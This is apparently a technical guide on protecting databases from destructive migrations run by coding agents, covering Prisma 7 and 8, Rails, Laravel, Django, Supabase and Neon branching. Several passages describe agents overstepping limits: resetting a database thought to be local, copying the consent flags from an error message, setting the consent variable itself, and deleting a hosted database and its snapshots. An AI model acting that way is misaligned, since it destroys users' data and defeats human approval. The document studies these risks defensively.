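| Rails label | A row in the database | Rails, when it migrates or loads a schema | Someone migrated a live database under the development setting, or only another tool has migrated it | On a restored copy of production or staging |
| Rails test for local databases | The host in the connection settings | Whoever writes the settings | Production is behind a tunnel | When a local database runs in its own container |
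| Laravel confirmation | `APP_ENV` | Whoever configures the machine | A laptop set to `local` connects to production | On a disposable site set to `production` |
| Laravel prohibition | A condition in the code, usually `APP_ENV` | The project's developers | The same laptop, if the condition uses `APP_ENV` | When a team needs an urgent rollback |
| Flyway `cleanDisabled` | A setting | Flyway by default, then the project's developers | Someone has turned it off in a shared file | On a test database, until someone turns it off |
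| Spring Boot default | The type of database connection | Spring Boot | A developer has chosen `create-drop` explicitly | On a disposable database outside the application |
| Prisma agent check | The program running the command | Prisma | Prisma doesn't recognize the caller, or the caller is a person | When an agent resets a database meant for it |
| Restricted database account | The account's permissions | The database administrator | The account can still delete rows, or someone uses the owner's credentials | When a legitimate migration has to drop something |

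## Repairing drift without a reset, and resetting only throwaway copies

Developers can repair most schema drift without deleting any rows. For example, a developer can repair the drift caused by the shop's hand-added `notes` column by adding a migration file and an entry in production's history table, without changing the `customers` table.

### Recording the hand-added column

In Prisma 7, the developer first adds an optional `notes` field to the code, either by hand or with `db pull`, which copies the live structure into the code. Then, with `DATABASE_URL` set to production and an empty scratch database configured as the shadow database, the developer runs four steps:

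```text
# 1. Write the SQL that leads from the migration files to the live schema
npx prisma migrate diff \
  --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-config-datasource --script > notes.sql

# 2. Turn the SQL into a migration
mkdir prisma/migrations/20260402090000_add_notes
mv notes.sql prisma/migrations/20260402090000_add_notes/migration.sql

# 3. Record the migration on production without running it
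npx prisma migrate resolve --applied 20260402090000_add_notes

# 4. Check that the files and the live schema now match
npx prisma migrate diff \
  --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-config-datasource --exit-code
```

The first step produces `ALTER TABLE "customers" ADD COLUMN "notes" TEXT;`. If the developer reversed the comparison, going from the live schema to the files, Prisma would write SQL that drops the column. When Prisma introduced `migrate diff` in 2022, it suggested either piping the SQL straight into a command that executes it or saving it to a file and inspecting it first. Saving it is safer because the developer can catch a reversed comparison before it deletes 400 delivery instructions.

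In the third step, Prisma adds a fourth row to `_prisma_migrations` with the new file's checksum but doesn't run the SQL. The last step should return exit code 0, which means Prisma found no differences.

If someone deploys the new file to production before the third step, the migration fails, and the same `migrate resolve` command clears the failure.

The two comparisons replay the migration files in a shadow database, so they can empty a production database that is configured as one, as happened to Wisp. Since August 2026, Prisma 7 has reduced this risk by stopping with error `P3025` if `shadowDatabaseUrl` points to the project's real database. Before that, Prisma acknowledged, `migrate diff` in that setup "wiped your schema and reported nothing". It's unclear from the changelog entry whether the check recognizes the same database under a different address, and older versions don't have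 it.

Prisma's troubleshooting guide for development databases recommends a different way to keep a manual change. The developer runs `db pull` and then `migrate dev`. According to Prisma, the second command prompts for a reset before applying the old migrations and the new one. This keeps the column but deletes all the data in the database. If the development database holds data worth keeping, the developer can use `migrate resolve` there too.

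### The same repair in other tools

Other tools can also record a migration without running it. In the table, the Django application is called `shop`.

| Tool | Command | Does it compare the tables first? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma 7 | `prisma migrate resolve --applied 20260402090000_add_notes` | No |
| Django | `python manage.py migrate shop 0004_add_notes --fake` | No |
| Supabase | `supabase migration repair 20260402090000 --status applied` | No |
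| Prisma 8, for a database without a marker | `prisma db sign` | Yes |

Django's `migrate --fake` marks every unapplied migration up to the named one as applied. If `0003` has never run on production either, it is marked along with `0004`. Naming a migration older than the current one removes the later entries from the record.

By default, Supabase's `migration repair` acts on the linked hosted project, while `supabase db reset` acts on the local database. Marking a migration as `reverted` with `migration repair` deletes its entry from the migration history but doesn't undo its changes.

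Teams use the same commands to baseline a database that already has tables. In a guide from the company PodPlay, developers baseline staging and production by marking two migrations as applied, including an initial one named `init`. To regenerate the initial migration, they point `DATABASE_URL` to an empty database, delete the migrations folder, run `migrate dev`, and switch the variable back to staging.

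If the developer forgot to switch to the empty database, `migrate dev` would treat every table on staging as drift and, in versions up to 6.4.1, offer to reset the staging database.

### When the history is wrong

Marking a migration as applied when the database lacks its changes hides the drift. Suppose the developer also marks `add_notes` as applied on staging, where nobody ever added the column. On the next deployment, Prisma has no migrations left to run and reports success. The application then fails when saving a delivery instruction, and the history table misleads anyone looking for the cause because it lists the migration as applied.

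The difference can be smaller. If the support staff's column had a 200-character limit and the migration creates one with no limit, production would cut off or reject longer instructions that work on every laptop. Writing the migration with `ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS` removes the need to mark it as applied, but PostgreSQL would check only the column's name and would not detect the different limit.

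Running the comparison after `migrate resolve` catches both mistakes, as long as the developer runs it on every database where they marked the migration. It can't catch missing rows. Suppose a migration creates a table of shipping countries and fills it. If the developer marks that migration as applied on a database where the table exists but is empty, the comparison will find no difference between the schemas, even though the countries are missing.

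Comparison tools also miss some parts of a schema. Valleteau and Xie (2026) explain in *Declarative Schemas 2.0 with pg-delta* why Supabase replaced the tool its command-line program had used to compare schemas since 2021. The old tool never reported changes to domains, which are custom types with their own rules, so developers had to read each generated migration line by line to find what was missing. The new tool also covers permissions and row-level security policies, which decide which rows each user may see. A tool that ignores those policies could report no differences even when one customer can read another's orders.

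### How Prisma 8 avoids the reset

Prisma 8 plans and applies migrations differently, so most of the conditions that led Prisma 7 to propose a reset no longer apply. Prisma 8 calls the code's description of the tables a contract.

When a developer runs `migration plan`, Prisma compares the new version of the contract with an earlier one, without connecting to a database. Because it no longer replays old SQL files, it doesn't need a shadow database.

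The `db migrate` command reads the marker, the database's record of its schema version, before it starts and checks the database before and after each change. Prisma's *Applying a migration* states that a whole run on PostgreSQL happens in a single transaction, so a failure at any step leaves the database as it was. On MongoDB, operations that finished before a failure stay in place.

The `notes` repair is simpler because `db migrate` skips changes that are already in place. The developer adds the field to the contract, plans a migration and applies it everywhere, without having to mark it as applied on production. For drift caused by `db update`, Prisma recommends planning the missing migration afterwards and specifying its starting version explicitly.

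Ordering migrations by what they depend on is an older idea than Prisma 8. Prisma credits the migration tools Sqitch and Atlas with exploring it first.

The marker records the schema's version but not whose data the tables hold, so Madden's post overstates what it can catch. Madden writes that a wrong connection string stops "with a refusal and a diagnosis". That is true if the string leads to another project's database, or to a database at a version the developer's files don't include. But the shop's laptop and production databases share one history. If production is one migration behind the laptop, its marker is a valid starting point, and `db migrate` will apply the pending migration there.

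### A reset attempt on the wrong database

Suppose the shop has moved to Prisma 8 and its production database has all four migrations. A developer switches to the February checkout branch, which contains only the first two, and asks an agent to prepare a clean development database. The terminal still has the production address in `DATABASE_URL`.

The agent tries `prisma migrate reset`, but Prisma 8 has no such command. It then tries `db migrate`. The marker records the version created by `add_notes`, which isn't on this branch, so Prisma stops with a mismatch error and leaves the database unchanged.

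The error message suggests using `db update` for a database whose migration history doesn't matter and new migrations for a database such as production. The agent has to know which kind of database this is to choose correctly. It believes it is working on the laptop, so it runs `db update`.

Prisma compares the live tables with the branch's contract and finds that matching them would delete the `birthday` and `notes` columns and the newsletter program's table. Prisma's *db update* describes what happens next in a non-interactive run. The command fails with a `CLI.CONSENT_REQUIRED` error, which lists each loss that nobody has approved and the flags that would approve it. The agent could copy them into a second attempt:

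```text
npx prisma db update --no-interactive \
  --delete Customer.birthday \
  --delete Customer.notes \
  --delete public.newsletter_signups
```

This command would delete 10,000 birthdays, 400 delivery instructions and 3,000 newsletter subscribers. The customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers would remain, whereas a Prisma 7 reset would have deleted those too.

The damage might also be hard to notice. Prisma would set the marker to the branch's older version. The next deployment from the main branch would start from that version, run `add_birthday` and `add_notes` again, and recreate both columns without their contents, so a schema check would then pass.

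Naming each loss is still a large improvement on Prisma 7's `--accept-data-loss`. If an agent is working on a branch with no birthday field and sees `Customer.birthday` in the error, it has a specific reason to stop and ask. But the list doesn't include row counts or identify the database as production, and the error still supplies the flags needed to continue.

The design became stricter during 2026. In July, Madden described a single `-y` flag that accepted every destructive operation in the current plan, so a script with that flag would have approved whatever the plan contained that day. By November, Prisma required a separate `--delete` flag for each loss, and a general confirmation flag no longer counted as approval. A run now fails if a `--delete` flag matches no pending loss. If a developer leaves `--delete Customer.fax` in a script after the column has gone, the script stops the next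 time it runs and can't approve the loss of the birthdays without anyone noticing.

A developer can also use `--rename Customer.name:Customer.fullName` to keep a column's contents, which `db push` in Prisma 7 had no way to do.

### What the redesign leaves open

**An approved migration can still drop a table.** `migration plan` prompts about data loss when it writes a migration, but an agent can bypass the prompt with the same `--delete` flags. After that, `db migrate` runs destructive operations without a prompt. Prisma therefore tells developers to review the migration before applying it. This works if a colleague reads the files before they reach production, but an agent that plans and applies a migration in one session leaves no time for review.

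An agent with full credentials can also bypass Prisma and send raw SQL. Prisma advises developers who want a reset to drop and recreate the database with their own tools. An agent can follow that advice on the wrong database as easily as a person can.

Prisma's documentation also lists a feature called database policies, which lets a database record how it may change and what data it protects. Storing this information in the database, as Rails does with its environment label, would address the marker's weakness.

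Nearly all the evidence for the redesign comes from Prisma. In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, Madden (2026) says he is the lead developer and that he designed the migration system and proposed the rewrite. He calls the design better than any other on the market, but acknowledges that the company's priorities "will be biased toward our financial incentives", which include selling database hosting. The mechanisms are documented in enough detail to judge directly. But none of the agent evaluations described earlier used Prisma 8, so there is no independent measurement of how many databases it saves.

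The software was also unfinished in autumn 2026. On September 9, Madden expected the final release in four to eight weeks. On October 12, Datta (2026) wrote in *We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8* only that Prisma expected it "later this year". Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* list another release candidate on November 6, with seven breaking changes. In mid-November, Prisma still described version 8 as a release candidate, although it was already the default install.

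New projects therefore get the redesign unless a developer chooses the older version, while existing projects keep the old commands until someone upgrades them. Madden promised 12 months of bug fixes and security updates for Prisma 7, starting in September, so agents will probably keep encountering `migrate reset` well into 2027.

### A new database for each task

The other remedy is to give each agent task a throwaway database, so that the old assumption that the database is disposable holds. The agent can then use any reset command.

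*What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026) proposes rules for `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read. Under these rules, the agent runs `npx create-db@latest --json` when a task needs a database. Prisma creates a temporary PostgreSQL database, without requiring an account, and returns a connection string, which the agent uses as `DATABASE_URL` for the task. Sundarani writes that Prisma deletes the database after 72 hours unless someone claims it, though another page of Prisma's documentation gives 24 hours.

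Under these rules, the agent may reset or drop a database it created for the current task but needs a person's confirmation for any other. Before proposing a migration, it must apply the full migration history to a new temporary database and run the tests there.

For the shop, this would show that the four migrations run in order and that the code works with the resulting table. It wouldn't show whether adding a mandatory column fails when the table already holds 10,000 customers, because the temporary database is empty. Sundarani acknowledges this and therefore keeps a human review of the SQL. A larger set of invented customers would help, but it would only test the kinds of data that somebody thought to include.

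Branching solves this problem by starting from a copy. Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting company, lets developers create a branch that starts with all the tables and rows of the parent database. The branch shares the parent's stored data and saves only later changes, so creating one takes seconds even when the database is large. Changes on the branch don't affect the parent.

If the shop gives an agent a branch of its production database, the agent can test the mandatory column against all 10,000 customer records. If the agent resets the branch, the developer can get the records back by deleting the branch and creating another, or by restoring the branch to its parent's current state.

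However, a branch of production contains real people's names, email addresses and birthdays. The agent may send rows to the company that runs its model, and a test that sends emails could reach real customers. A team can avoid this by branching from an anonymized database, or by copying only the structure and loading seed data, though the second option has some of the weaknesses of an empty database.

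### Keeping live credentials out of reach

A temporary database protects production only while the agent is using it. Suppose the shop's `.env` file contains the production address and the agent sets the temporary one for a single command:

```text
DATABASE_URL="postgresql://...temporary..." npx prisma migrate reset --force
# resets the temporary database

npx prisma migrate reset --force
# dotenv finds no value in the shell and loads the address from .env
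```

The second command acts on production. An agent can easily make this mistake because some agent programs start a new shell for each command, which loses any variable set in the previous one. A temporary database that expires mid-task creates a similar danger. The agent gets a connection error, looks for a working address and finds the one in `.env`.

One of Sundarani's rules leaves this fallback in place. It forbids the agent to replace an existing `DATABASE_URL` in `.env` with a temporary one, so that colleagues don't end up with an address that stops working. That is sensible for a shared file, but it leaves the team's database as the default. Running the agent in a container or separate working folder whose only `.env` file contains the temporary address would be safer, because the agent would then use the temporary database even if the variable were missing from the shell.

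Sundarani points out that the written rules can't enforce any of this. An agent can bypass even Prisma 7's check for coding agents by setting an environment variable that is supposed to contain the user's consent, so Sundarani's rules forbid the agent from setting that variable itself.

On Neon, a branch normally keeps its parent's database accounts and passwords, so an agent that has the connection string for a branch of production needs only production's host name to log in to production. If the team marks the production branch as protected, Neon generates new passwords for the branches made from it.

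Madden's longer-term solution is to stop giving the agent the database connection string. Prisma has announced a service for its own hosted databases, the Prisma Migration Runner, that would test a migration on a duplicate of production, then make a backup and apply the migration itself. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but no database password. Prisma described the service as "coming soon" in July 2026, and its documentation that autumn still listed rehearsals on a throwaway copy as not built. Someone would still have to read each migration, because the service could run an approved `DROP COLUMN` without error and delete data that was still needed.

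The credentials needed to create branches can be more dangerous than a database password, because an account key that lets an agent create and delete branches may also let it delete the production database and its backups. In one accident Madden cites, an agent deleted a database hosted by Amazon along with its snapshots. It is safer for a script outside the agent's environment to hold the account key, create the branch before the task starts, and pass the agent only that branch's connection string.
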